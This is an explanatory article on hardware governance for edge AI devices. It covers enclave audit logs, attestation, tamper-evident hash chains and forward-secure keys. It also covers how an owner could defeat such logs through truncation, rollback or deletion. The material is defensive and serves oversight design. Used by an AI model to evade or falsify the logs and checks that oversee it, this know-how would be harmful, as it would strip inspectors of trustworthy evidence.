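# Hardware governance features for edge AI: enclave audit logs, federated traceability and built-in energy limits

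## What are hardware governance features, and why are they proposed for edge devices?

Hardware governance features are functions that a chip maker builds into a chip so that someone other than its user can check or restrict what the chip does. In AI policy, most thinking about them concerns the large accelerators in data centres. Applying them to edge devices is a newer and much less developed idea. These devices, such as cars, robots, cameras and medical implants, run AI where people use it, often with little power and a poor network connection.

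Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, recommend designing governance features into future AI hardware and name three candidates. The first is a secure enclave for audit logging, a protected part of the chip that records what the system did. The second is federated traceability, the ability to link a model's behaviour to the devices, versions and training participants behind it when no single party holds all the records. The third is a hardwired energy ceiling, a limit built into the hardware on how many joules a device may spend over a task or a period. The researchers expect these features to allow governance while the system is running and to reduce reliance on post hoc interpretability, meaning methods that try to explain a trained model's output or inner workings after the fact. They expect this to matter most "in decentralized or edge deployments".

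Kashif and colleagues propose the three features but do not design them. They give no circuit, log format, list of attackers, cost estimate or figure for the energy ceiling. This is forgivable in a short paper mainly about regulation, but any judgement about the features has to rest on other people's engineering.

For the general idea they cite one work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, wrote up an August 2024 workshop of researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. They use "hardware-enabled mechanism" for anything that advances an AI policy goal through functions embedded in the hardware that develops or runs AI, and they add that some of these mechanisms may need only a firmware update, because the chip already has the necessary security parts. They describe four:

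- trustworthy reports about training and use, such as how much computation a job took
- proof of which chips form a cluster
- proof of a chip's location
- licences without which a chip stops working

Only the reports closely resemble anything on Kashif and colleagues' list. The licences are a kind of limit, but on computation rather than energy.

O'Gara and colleagues also aim their mechanisms at a different target: frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Part of their case is that this involves few chips and companies. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for those chips would leave almost everyone else unaffected. Edge devices lack that advantage because they are numerous, cheap and spread among owners of every size. A mechanism that adds a trivial sum to the price of a data-centre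 accelerator could be a serious expense in a doorbell camera. Kashif and colleagues do not discuss the change from data centres to edge devices.

### The argument from chips that learn in use

Kashif and colleagues write mainly about neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by the brain and keep memory and computation together. Many compute with sparse events called spikes, and some keep learning while in use. But they argue that AI rules are based on the assumption that a developer trains a model once, in one place, on conventional chips, and then leaves it alone. They identify three regulatory tools that depend on this assumption.

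Kashif and colleagues begin with compute thresholds. Regulators use the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, basic arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point) as a rough proxy for how capable and risky a model is. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Kashif and colleagues treat that order as current law, but a later order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). They object to these thresholds because a spiking chip does useful work with very few FLOPs, so counting FLOPs misses that work.

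The next tool is inspection of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Documentation duties and audits depend on an inspector having access to a stable set of weights. If a chip adjusts its own weights as it works, the model running in June may differ from the one certified in January. Kashif and colleagues add that tiny differences in weights can change the dynamics of a whole spiking network, which makes tests hard to repeat. They also say that even a simple heat map of what the network attended to would require correlating spikes across millions of neurons at microsecond resolution.

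Dataset rules have a related problem. The law can require a developer to document a training set, but a device that learns from whatever its camera and microphone pick up has no such set, and the passers-by it learned from never gave consent.

The argument about weights seems to merit the most attention, since certification means less when the certified object keeps changing. The argument about compute is weak for edge devices in particular. Kashif and colleagues gloss FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, whereas the EU and US training thresholds count the total operations used to train a model. A pedestrian detector for a small robot would fall far below 10²⁵ operations on any chip, neuromorphic or not, and that threshold was not meant to cover such models.

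### Does NorthPole support the argument?

Kashif and colleagues base the compute argument on one example, NorthPole, a research chip from IBM. They treat it as event-driven, which would mean that it computes only when an input triggers it, but IBM's own papers describe a different kind of chip. They present IBM's benchmark results as evidence that event-driven chips can escape compute thresholds.

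*IBM NorthPole Neural Inference Machine* (Modha, Akopyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the operation of the NorthPole chip's cores as "fully prescheduled" and deterministic, with no branching that depends on the data. The chip carries out the same sequence of steps for every image, whereas an event-driven chip's workload rises and falls with the input.

Its operations are also easy to count. Each of the chip's 256 cores performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 8-bit precision, according to *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024), which Kashif and colleagues cite. The fastest clock in the tests reported in *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor* (Akopyan, Risk and colleagues, 2024) was 400 MHz, or 400 million cycles per second. Multiplying the three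 numbers gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. IBM also counts operations this way for its products. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) gives 60 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision for a rack of 288 cards, which is also about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ per card. Most of these are integer operations, so a rule that counts only floating-point operations would, read literally, exclude them. That problem is unrelated to spikes, and better drafting would fix it.

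IBM's NorthPole chip does not learn while it runs, though Kashif and colleagues cite a paper about it, by Appuswamy and colleagues, for the statement that neuromorphic systems learn continuously and update in real time. In that paper, the software loads the weights when it configures the cards, and they then stay in on-chip memory. IBM had trained the model beforehand on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of computer code, then on a further 8.5 billion to recover the accuracy lost by storing its numbers at lower precision. The commentary *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* quotes IBM's 2023 article in *Science*: the chip "does not support training or scientific computation".

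The benchmark model is small enough to fall well below the EU threshold for training compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, that is 1.8 × 10²² operations, or roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. Whether the trained model then runs on NorthPole or an ordinary graphics processor doesn't affect the count, because the threshold applies to training.

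So the example does not support the claim. If anything, NorthPole would be easy to audit. Akopyan and colleagues explain that the compiler puts all the model's parameters and the instructions for running it into one file, which an inspector could copy and compare with an approved version. The benchmark does show that NorthPole is efficient, producing about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an Nvidia H100 in its fastest-responding setup. The confusion may arise because IBM's earlier TrueNorth chip did compute with spikes, and IBM describes both chips as brain-inspired.

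Intel's Loihi is a better example, since its designers presented it in 2018 as a processor with on-chip learning. Kashif and colleagues cite it too, along with a suggested statistic for how many of its weights such a chip changes as it runs. The worry about certification applies to chips like Loihi, but also to many devices with no neuromorphic parts, because a conventional processor can retrain a small model on the data it collects. The problem is learning after certification, and the paper would have been stronger if it had argued from that directly.

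### The building blocks, in one delivery robot

The three features use a few ideas from computer security and one from machine learning. A robot that delivers groceries along pavements can illustrate all of these ideas.

The robot is the edge device. Its camera feeds a neural network that picks out pedestrians, and a controller steers around them. The delivery company is the operator, meaning it possesses and runs the robot, and its staff can open the casing with a screwdriver. Suppose the city permits only robots with an approved pedestrian detector. The city's inspector is then the verifier, the outside party who checks the robot's records or limits and would prefer not to rely on the company's word.

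An **enclave**, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of the robot's chip that runs its own code and holds keys out of reach of the main operating system. A hacker who takes over the operating system should still be unable to read those keys or alter the enclave's programs. However, Ansari recounts repeated successful attacks on SGX, Intel's enclave technology, and warns against assuming that security shown under data-centre conditions will carry over to edge devices.

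The **root of trust** consists of the keys and first code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. The enclave and all the chip's later security claims depend on it. If an attacker copies the root key, the attacker's laptop can impersonate the robot, and no higher-level check will detect the substitution.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a **hash**. The common hash function SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, whether the input is one word or the robot's entire pedestrian detector. Changing a single weight in the detector gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The inspector can therefore recognise the approved model by its hash, without storing or seeing the model. A hash alone does not show who produced it, because anyone can compute the hash of any data.

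To show where a record came from, the robot can use the record and a secret key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC). A recipient who has the same key repeats the computation and compares tags. This is fast and takes little energy, which suits a small battery. However, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the company and the city both hold the key and later dispute a record, a court cannot tell from the tag which of them wrote it.

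A **digital signature** solves that problem with a pair of keys. The enclave signs with a private key that never leaves it, and everyone else checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign. The inspector can therefore verify the robot's records but not forge them. Signatures require more computation than MACs, so designers of small devices often have to choose which records to sign.

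**Attestation.** The robot can now make a signed statement about which hardware and software it is running, which an outsider can check. O'Gara and colleagues set out the basic sequence, and on the robot it might go like this:

1. A security module in the chip creates a key pair, and the inspector receives the public key before any measurements begin.
2. When the robot starts, the root of trust hashes the first piece of software before handing over control. Each piece then hashes the next, up to the pedestrian detector.
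3. The inspector sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, so that the company cannot replay last month's honest answer.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved list.

Data-centre chips already do something close to this. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, starts only with signed firmware and issues attestation reports. For the robot, a valid attestation shows the inspector only that a genuine chip loaded the approved detector. It does not show whether the detector is any good or whether there is mud on the camera lens.

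Federated learning lets the company improve its robots' detector without collecting all their street footage on a server, which would be intrusive and expensive to transmit. Each robot trains its own copy of the detector on its own footage and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes from, say, a thousand robots and sends out the new version. Because the footage stays on the robots, nobody has a complete set of data in which to look for the reason if the new version starts to overlook wheelchairs.

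### Recording, linking and limiting

If the robot had all three features and knocked someone down, the enclave log could preserve the hash of the detector in use, the time, and the detector's output in the seconds before the collision. Federated traceability would connect that version of the detector to the training rounds and robots that shaped it. The energy ceiling would have acted before the accident by capping the energy the robot could spend, without using any information about what the robot was about to do.

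The features therefore fail in different ways. A log can be incomplete or false, a link can break when one participant deletes its files, and a limit can be too loose to matter or so tight that the robot stops in the middle of a road. The claim about interpretability also applies to some of them better than others. An energy limit doesn't help anyone explain a model, though at most it could make some explanations less necessary.

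Ansari's paper is the most systematic guide to how near such things are to working. It sorts 20 mechanisms by function into seven for monitoring (seeing what computing power does), six for verification (proving claims about it) and seven for enforcement (constraining it). Each gets a rating on a four-level scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step engineering scale that runs from a bare concept at 1 to a proven system at 9:

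- *Currently deployable* (levels 7–9): working prototypes or production systems exist.
- *Near-term* (levels 4–6): the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- *Requires R&D* (levels 2–3): it is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- *Speculative* (level 1): there is a concept and no clear path to building it.

The ratings reflect the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms have two ratings because they have an easy version and a hard version. None of the 20 mechanisms is an enclave audit log for an edge device, a federated tracing system or a built-in energy limit, so the matches below are approximate.

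| Feature | Function | Nearest mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave audit log | Record | Enclaves that attest to a workload | Requires R&D |
| | | Remote attestation | Near-term on existing commercial enclaves; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Federated traceability | Link | Chip registry | Near-term |
| | | Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Energy ceiling | Limit | On-chip metering of computation | Requires R&D |
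| | | Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D |

The matches get weaker further down the table. Attestation is a component of a trustworthy log. Proof of training is a weaker match for federated traceability. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training, and a verifier replays parts of the run to confirm them, but a replay needs the training data, which in federated learning never leaves the devices. For the energy limit, the taxonomy includes meters that count operations and switches that halt a chip when its licence expires. It also includes power monitoring, rated currently deployable, but that means reading the electricity meter of a whole data centre, which doesn't limit energy use.

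Nearly all of this evidence comes from data-centre chips, and more of it concerns training models than using them. Ansari acknowledges the focus on training, but the robot does most of its work after training. Ansari says little about edge hardware beyond suggesting that Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, an enclave design for the kind of processor found in phones, could be useful for monitoring AI on edge devices while it runs.

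Still, the taxonomy contains perhaps the best argument for the proposal, though Kashif and colleagues do not make it. Several of the mechanisms that work today depend on a cloud provider, which operates the chips its customers use. The provider already keeps billing records, sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can close an account. Ansari points out that these records do not cover computers on users' own premises. They do not cover a delivery robot either. No provider meters the robot's work or holds a second copy of its history, and for much of the day it may have no connection for sending one. The robot therefore has to produce any trustworthy record of what it did, even though the company under investigation owns the robot.

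## How does an enclave keep a log that cannot be secretly rewritten?

An inspector who doesn't trust the company that owns the delivery robot must still be able to trust the robot's log. Engineers distinguish tamper-proof logs, which nobody can change, from tamper-evident logs, in which any change can be detected. Cryptography alone provides only tamper evidence, which is all that most logging schemes offer.

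The basic method comes from Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), which describes a machine that keeps a log in hostile surroundings and only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. One of its examples is a computer whose keeper may later want to "rewrite history", which is roughly the delivery company's position after an accident. Once an attacker controls the machine, the attacker can make it log anything, so a scheme can protect only the entries written before then. Nobody has found a way around this, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, has the same limit.

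### Chained entries and erased keys

Suppose the robot writes ten lines a second to an ordinary text file, and line 500 reads "pedestrian, 3 m ahead". Anyone who can open the file can change the line to "path clear", and nothing will look wrong.

A **hash chain** makes the edit visible. Each entry carries a fingerprint of its own content joined to the fingerprint of the entry before it. *CUSTOS* (2026), a security design that includes an evidence log, uses about the simplest formula possible:

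hᵢ = SHA-256(recordᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

The double bar means "joined end to end". If someone edits line 500, its hash changes, which changes the hash of line 501, and so on to the end of the file. An inspector who already holds the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere before it, including two swapped entries.

But the company could edit line 500 and recompute every later hash on a laptop in a moment, and the new chain would be consistent. Only a copy of a later hash stored elsewhere would expose the forgery. Engineers call storing such a copy "anchoring". In the *CUSTOS* tests, the log is anchored every 1,000 records, and only changes made after anchoring can be detected. At ten records a second, up to 100 seconds of the robot's history would be open to rewriting at any time.

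The robot adds a keyed tag, or MAC, to each entry so that a recomputed chain can be detected. The tag is computed over the current chain value, which depends on all the earlier entries, so one correct tag authenticates the whole log up to that point. A forger can rebuild the chain without the key, but must steal the key to rebuild the tags as well.

Schneier and Kelsey's scheme limits what a thief can steal by replacing the key after every entry. The machine runs the key through a one-way hash, keeps the result as the next key and erases the old one. *Faster Yet Safer* gives the rule as used in KennyLoggings, a later logger for Linux: compute Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), then erase Kᵢ. Someone who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can compute every later key, but recovering the key for entry 500 would mean reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. This property, called **forward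 integrity**, stops a thief from using a stolen key to forge entries made before the break-in.

In full, the 1998 scheme uses four formulas for entry j, where Dⱼ is the data, Wⱼ is the type of entry and Aⱼ is the current authentication key:

- Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ), the key that encrypts this entry
- Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Encrypt(Kⱼ, Dⱼ), Wⱼ), the hash chain
- Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), the tag
- Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), the next authentication key, after which the machine erases Aⱼ

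The trusted computer keeps the starting key, A₀, so it can work out every later key and check every tag. It can also give out individual encryption keys, such as giving an insurer the keys for collision entries but not for entries that contain customers' addresses. Because each encryption key comes from the authentication key by a one-way step, the insurer can read the collision entries but can't forge any.

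There is a small gap in this protection, because an entry is unprotected if the break-in happens after the machine writes it but before the machine erases its key. Bellare and Yee (2001) also applied forward-secure tags to logs, in work that began in the late 1990s, but their scheme changes the key at regular intervals. This requires fewer key changes but leaves every entry since the last change exposed.

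To start a log in Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the machine sends A₀ to the trusted computer in a signed and encrypted message, logs that message as its first entry, and waits for a signed reply. The trusted computer then has a record that the log exists, so the company can't wipe everything and claim the robot never started one.

All of this assumes that the machine was trustworthy at first and that an attacker arrived later. But a delivery company has full control of its robot's operating system from the first day, so it could copy A₀ from memory that day and forge entries for as long as it liked. This is why the hashing, tagging and erasing should happen inside an enclave.

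### Signing, sealing and handing over

The city could forge any MAC that it can check, so the enclave has to sign the log as well as add a MAC. Signatures are slow on small chips. In *EmLog*, Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2017) measured both operations inside an enclave on an Arm development board. A MAC took 0.056 milliseconds and a signature took about 20 milliseconds, roughly 360 times as long.

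EmLog therefore collects entries into blocks and signs each block once. The signature covers the tags of all the entries, joined end to end, and anyone with the device's public key can confirm that the block came from that device. Because the signature covers the tags and not the text, an outsider still needs the secret keys to confirm that the text matches the tags, a limitation that Shepherd and colleagues do not discuss. Signing ordinary hashes of the entries would avoid this with almost no extra overhead.

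The enclave rarely has much storage of its own, so it has to store the blocks elsewhere. **Sealing** means encrypting data under a key that only one enclave program can obtain, with a built-in check that detects any alteration. The sealed file can be stored in the robot's ordinary flash memory. The main operating system cannot read the file or edit it undetected, but it can see that the file exists and delete it.

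The last step is handing the log to the inspector. EmLog's design calls for the robot's enclave and the inspector's machine to attest to each other. The enclave proves which logging program it is running, so the company can't substitute a doctored one. The inspector's machine attests so that a stranger can't pose as the inspector to collect private records. The two then open an encrypted channel. The enclave unseals the blocks and sends them through it, so the robot's main operating system never handles readable text.

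Shepherd and colleagues did not time the handover. *PDRIMA* (2025), which uses the same enclave software, OP-TEE, gives some idea of how long it takes to check an enclave program. Loading a 51-kilobyte program normally took 63 milliseconds. Hashing it during loading raised that to 80, and comparing the hash with an approved value raised it to 88. The delay hardly matters because it would occur only when the robot loaded the logger.

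### Truncation, rollback and deletion

An attacker who can't alter entries may still be able to remove some. The latest entries are the easiest to remove because the chain that remains is still valid. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes this truncation attack on KennyLoggings, which stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries. The attacker deletes the recent entries and replaces the current tag with an old one, leaving a log that passes every check.

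Schneier and Kelsey's erased keys give some protection against truncation. Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 500 and cuts the log back to entry 400. The key for entry 401 no longer exists, so the intruder can't add valid entries after entry 400. The trusted computer will detect the cut at the next contact. A machine that shuts its log down properly also writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so a log without a closing entry is suspicious.

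Rollback defeats that protection. For example, the company could copy the robot's entire flash memory at noon on Monday, then restore that copy after the robot hits someone on Tuesday. If the logging key was in the sealed storage, this also brings back Monday's key, which the enclave had erased. The enclave then continues the log from Monday noon, and its new entries fit the chain perfectly. Sealing doesn't prevent this, because the old file is a genuine sealed file.

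Detecting rollback requires a record, kept outside the restored storage, of how far the log had got. This could be a hardware counter that only goes up, or a chain value that an inspector received before the rollback. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines in a group exchange chain values and log the ones they receive. Two delivery robots that meet on a pavement could do this by short-range radio. To hide a rollback, the company would then also have to alter the other robot's log, which would be difficult if a competitor owned that robot.

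Deletion is the hardest kind of tampering to deal with. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can prevent it, and that prevention requires write-once hardware such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. If the machine eventually reports to someone, cryptography can reveal that entries are missing, but not what they contained. A company may therefore much prefer a visible gap to records that would prove it negligent.

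Write-once storage used to be expensive or obscure, but this may be changing. *The Reverse File System* (Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador, December 2025) describes a device called Socarrat, built from a Raspberry Pi 4, a memory card and a 1-terabyte disk for about €100. It appears to the host computer as an ordinary USB disk. Socarrat works out which file each raw disk write would change, accepts additions to the end of the log and discards everything else. An administrator with full control of the computer can't get past this through software, though the owner of a robot could presumably unplug the device.

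Accidental failures complicate all of these checks. A crash can destroy entries or tags that were still in memory, and the log then fails its integrity check just as if someone had tampered with it. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022), in *HARDLOG*, count such false alarms among the main weaknesses of tamper-evident logging, partly because crashes are common. Robots with ageing batteries would regularly cause false alarms. The inspector would need to set a limit on how many gaps to accept, and a company could try to hide deliberate deletions by keeping the number of gaps within that limit.

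### EmLog, a design for small devices

EmLog is the most complete attempt to combine these parts on an edge chip. Shepherd and colleagues meant it for devices such as health monitors and fall detectors, whose logs might be needed to establish how someone was harmed. Earlier enclave loggers protected records only once they reached a server, so whoever controlled the device could alter them before sending them.

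The test board had eight Arm Cortex-A53 cores at 1.2 GHz and 2 GB of memory, which the researchers compare to a Raspberry Pi 3 or a Nest thermostat. Its enclave used TrustZone, Arm hardware that divides a processor into a normal side and a protected side. Linux ran on the normal side, and OP-TEE, a small open-source operating system for enclaves, ran on the protected side. The researchers tested the system with three sets of log entries: more than a million web-server records from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about 166,000 intrusion alerts from a student cyber-defence competition, and about 25,000 system messages from the board itself.

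The EmLog paper sets ten requirements for a logger. It should run in isolation from the main operating system, have forward integrity, keep entries confidential, support attestation and transfer logs securely. Outsiders should be able to check where a log came from. The log should resist truncation and reordering and lose little in a power cut, and its root of trust should suit small devices, ideally without an extra security chip. In the researchers' own comparison, EmLog meets all ten requirements, and none of ten earlier schemes does.

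Some of the requirements counted as passed are only partly met. EmLog resists truncation by limiting how many blocks wait in memory before sealing. This protects against losing the newest entries, but not against someone deleting the newest sealed files from the flash chip, which is hard to prevent without write-once storage, according to a footnote. The ten requirements do not cover rollback, although the prototype keeps its sealed blocks in the Linux file system, where the owner could restore an old copy.

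Forward integrity is also weaker in EmLog than in the 1998 scheme. Schneier and Kelsey's machine deletes its starting key, while EmLog keeps a permanent root logging key inside the enclave and derives a new intermediate key from it for each group of blocks. If one block's key leaks, an attacker can forge only the later blocks in that group, which is an improvement on a single long chain. But anyone who extracts the root key can regenerate every key the device has used. The signing key never changes either, so the integrity of past logs depends on the enclave remaining secure.

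Shepherd and colleagues assume that the enclave can be trusted. They exclude attacks on the hardware, including those that infer secrets from a chip's power consumption, and advise caution about military or government use. Their assumption seems fair for a wearable that its owner wants to protect from hackers, but it is much riskier when the person holding the device is under investigation.

Speed looks adequate, though the published headline is a little high. The abstract gives 430 to 625 log entries a second. The upper figure corresponds to 2,500 entries in 4.0 seconds, and in the detailed results that is how long the board took to verify 2,500 entries. Creating and storing them took 4.6 seconds. The creation times for the web-server records give these rates:

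| Entries stored together | Time to create and store | Entries per second | Time to collect them at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.229 s | 436 | 10 s |
| 1,000 | 1.90 s | 527 | 100 s |
| 2,500 | 4.62 s | 541 | 250 s |
| 5,000 | 9.10 s | 549 | 500 s |

The peak rate is about 549 entries a second. Storing entries in batches of 5,000 instead of 100 raises the rate by only a quarter, because each block of 100 must still be sealed separately, which takes about 116 milliseconds. The larger batch also needed 2 MB of working memory, twice the recommended maximum for a program in that enclave.

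Shepherd and colleagues also report two timings that conflict. They give about 1.5 milliseconds for deriving each entry's key, which would come to 150 milliseconds for a block of 100 entries, but they measured only about 70 milliseconds for creating a whole block of that size, including its signature. The whole-block measurement is probably the safer guide.

### Ten records a second

If the robot logs ten records a second, each with the time, the detector's output and the steering command, a block of 100 records fills every 10 seconds. Creating and storing each block on EmLog's board would take 0.23 seconds, so the logger would be busy about 2% of the time.

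The harder choice is how long to let entries wait in memory. If the robot saves entries to storage in batches of 100, a sudden power cut can destroy up to 10 seconds of records. With batches of 5,000, it can destroy up to 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. A collision is a likely cause of a power cut, and the lost entries would be those from just before the impact. The larger batch gains so little speed that this robot has no good reason to use it.

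The robot could instead store a block of ten entries every second. EmLog took about 40 milliseconds to create a block that small, mostly for the signature and a fixed setup time, and sealing would add perhaps another 100 or so, which fits easily into a second. But smaller blocks need more storage per entry. A sealed block of ten entries occupied about 16 kilobytes, or 1,638 bytes an entry, compared with 737 bytes an entry in blocks of 100, mainly because each sealed file has a fixed overhead.

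A day of continuous operation produces 864,000 entries of 737 bytes each, or about 640 MB. Six months would take about 117 GB. EmLog's board had 32 GB of flash memory, which would fill in 50 days even if it held nothing else. With one-second blocks, six months would take about 260 GB. Memory cards of that size are cheap enough for a delivery robot but would be impractical in a small sensor, and a medical implant would need to log far less often.

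Much of this is waste that better engineering could remove. EmLog reserves 256 bytes for the text of every entry, although entries averaged between 94 and 165 characters across its three datasets.

A little backup power would also ease the trade-off between losing records and wasting space. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that their logging device needs only about a second of reserve power, which a capacitor can supply, to save what it holds and shut down cleanly. A second would be long enough for EmLog's board to finish one block of 100, but not 50 blocks, which would take nearly six seconds just to seal.

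### Logging without an enclave

Zhao and colleagues show how well a tamper-evident log can perform without an enclave. Their system, Nitro, runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, through eBPF, which lets small pre-checked programs run there. Nitro tags each entry immediately and then replaces the key, so an intruder who is still taking over the machine is already too late to get the key for the incriminating entries.

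Nitro updates its key in much the same way as the 1998 formulas. A keyed one-way function F derives three values from a secret state S: the next state F(S, 0), the next key F(S, 1) and a mask F(S, 2). Nitro adds each new tag to a running total and occasionally saves that total to disk, hidden by a mask. An intruder who cuts the log short can't recover an earlier total to put back, which fixes the truncation vulnerability in KennyLoggings. The saved totals also let an auditor find the part of a damaged log that is still sound.

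Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro is 10 to 25 times faster than earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster on realistic workloads. They also measured how many entries each system dropped when it couldn't keep up, which few earlier papers on tamper-evident logs had done. Nitro never lost more than 2.2%, while a rival system, QuickLog2, lost 31% in one of seven stress tests and at least 90% in the other six. In their introduction, they attribute losses of 31% to 98% to other systems in general, but the detailed results show that this range comes from QuickLog2 alone.

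The cause was mostly poor integration. When the researchers added Nitro's cryptography to a fast unprotected logger called eAudit without redesigning it, losses rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. A log can therefore be cryptographically sound and still be missing most events, even without an attack. These tests ran on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and 300 GB of memory, so they are a poor guide to losses on a robot, which would have far less computing power but also far fewer events to log.

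The larger obstacle to using Nitro for the robot is that its security depends on the attacker being unable to read secrets in the kernel's memory until the break-in, and the company can read them whenever it likes. Nitro would usefully protect the company's records from an intruder, but it wouldn't stop the company itself from tampering with the city's evidence.

### Moving the log out of reach

Some designs aim to prevent an attacker from reaching old entries at all. HardLog, built by Ahmad and colleagues, sends entries over a USB cable to a separate small computer that only accepts additions. Events that often precede an attack, such as starting a program, must wait until this computer confirms that it has their entries. Entries for all other events arrive within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of ordinary programs by an average of 6.3%.

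The logging device keeps its own index of where the next entry goes, and only a remote administrator with the right key can reset it. This also prevents rollback, since restoring the main computer's disk doesn't move the index. For the robot, the city would want to hold the administrator's key. Ahmad and colleagues designed HardLog for office computers under attack over a network, and they exclude physical attacks. Their design also blocks further activity when the log is full, which is reasonable for a laptop, but a robot would need to reach the kerb before it stopped.

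In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) considered 15 milliseconds too long because they found that a simple attack could overwrite a chosen spot in memory in about 5. Their system, OmniLog, needs no separate computer and copies each entry into protected memory before the event can go ahead. On an Arm board, the protected side of the chip takes sole control of an SD card, so an attacker who takes over Linux still can't reach the card.

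OmniLog's test is probably the best evidence that protected logging can be fast on an edge chip. The board had four Cortex-A53 cores, the same type as EmLog's, running slightly faster at 1.5 GHz. OmniLog recorded every request programs made to the operating system, with an average slowdown of 3.2%. Each entry took about 8,900 processor cycles, or 6 microseconds, including occasional waits for the SD card. EmLog takes about 1.8 milliseconds per entry, some 300 times as long. OmniLog's entries were also far smaller, at 55 to 68 bytes. If the robot's records were that compact, a day of them would take up about 50 MB, though a pedestrian detector's output may not compress as well as routine system events.

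OmniLog is faster partly because it protects entries by keeping Linux away from them and does not tag or sign each one. If the company takes out the SD card and edits it on a laptop, apparently nothing in the entries themselves will show the change. The prototype also has no way for an administrator to retrieve the log, though Gandhi and colleagues describe adding one as ordinary engineering. OmniLog saves its memory buffers before any shutdown that the operating system requests, but not when the battery is disconnected. The buffers hold 512 kilobytes, so more than 8,000 entries could be lost.

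The obvious design to try on the robot combines OmniLog's method with EmLog's. OmniLog's method could capture entries within microseconds, and the enclave could sign and seal a block every second or so, as EmLog does. Both have run on the same type of core under OP-TEE, so combining them looks feasible, but the combined overhead is unknown.

Published speeds for enclave logging on edge chips seem to stop with OmniLog in 2023. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, report more than 130,000 entries a second with under 5 MB of memory, but these figures don't show how fast an enclave on an edge chip can log. They ran the test on a workstation with synthetic logs, and they assume a trusted place to keep the final hash without building one.

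Their design does have one feature worth borrowing, a tree of hashes. Each hash covers the two below it, so a single root hash covers the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the robot would send about 14 hashes, or around a kilobyte. With Schneier and Kelsey's chain, the checker must work through every earlier key to reach that entry. The tree saves a lot of work if the inspector wants only the two seconds before a collision.

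Some recent research on small devices addresses another risk, that the log never reaches the verifier. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) concerns systems that record the path a program takes through its own code, in some cases with TrustZone protecting the record. Two earlier systems, ACFA and TRACES, ensure that the evidence eventually reaches the verifier, provided nobody blocks the network permanently. They do this by making the device wait in a secure state after it sends each report. Even a brief wait could be a problem for a robot crossing a road, for example. The 2026 work tries to shorten it.

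## What should an edge AI system record, and what does the law already require?

Hash chains, seals and signatures let an inspector check that nobody has changed an entry since the enclave wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the enclave received everything it should have. If the delivery robot's other software sends the enclave "path clear" while a child is standing in front of the wheels, the enclave will store that false message unchanged. A designer therefore has to deal with false readings, missing events and wrong clocks before choosing what to record.

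### False readings, missing events and wrong clocks

A false reading can result from mud on the lens or from deliberate tampering. In an ordinary design, the camera feeds the main operating system, which the delivery company controls, and the enclave gets only what that system passes on. The company could therefore substitute yesterday's footage of an empty pavement.

The remedy is to wire the camera directly to the enclave, much as OmniLog does with its SD card, but a camera produces far more data than a log. One uncompressed colour frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels is 6.2 MB, about six times the working memory recommended for a program in EmLog's enclave. The enclave doesn't have to hold a whole frame, though, because it can hash the picture piece by piece as it arrives and pass the pieces on.

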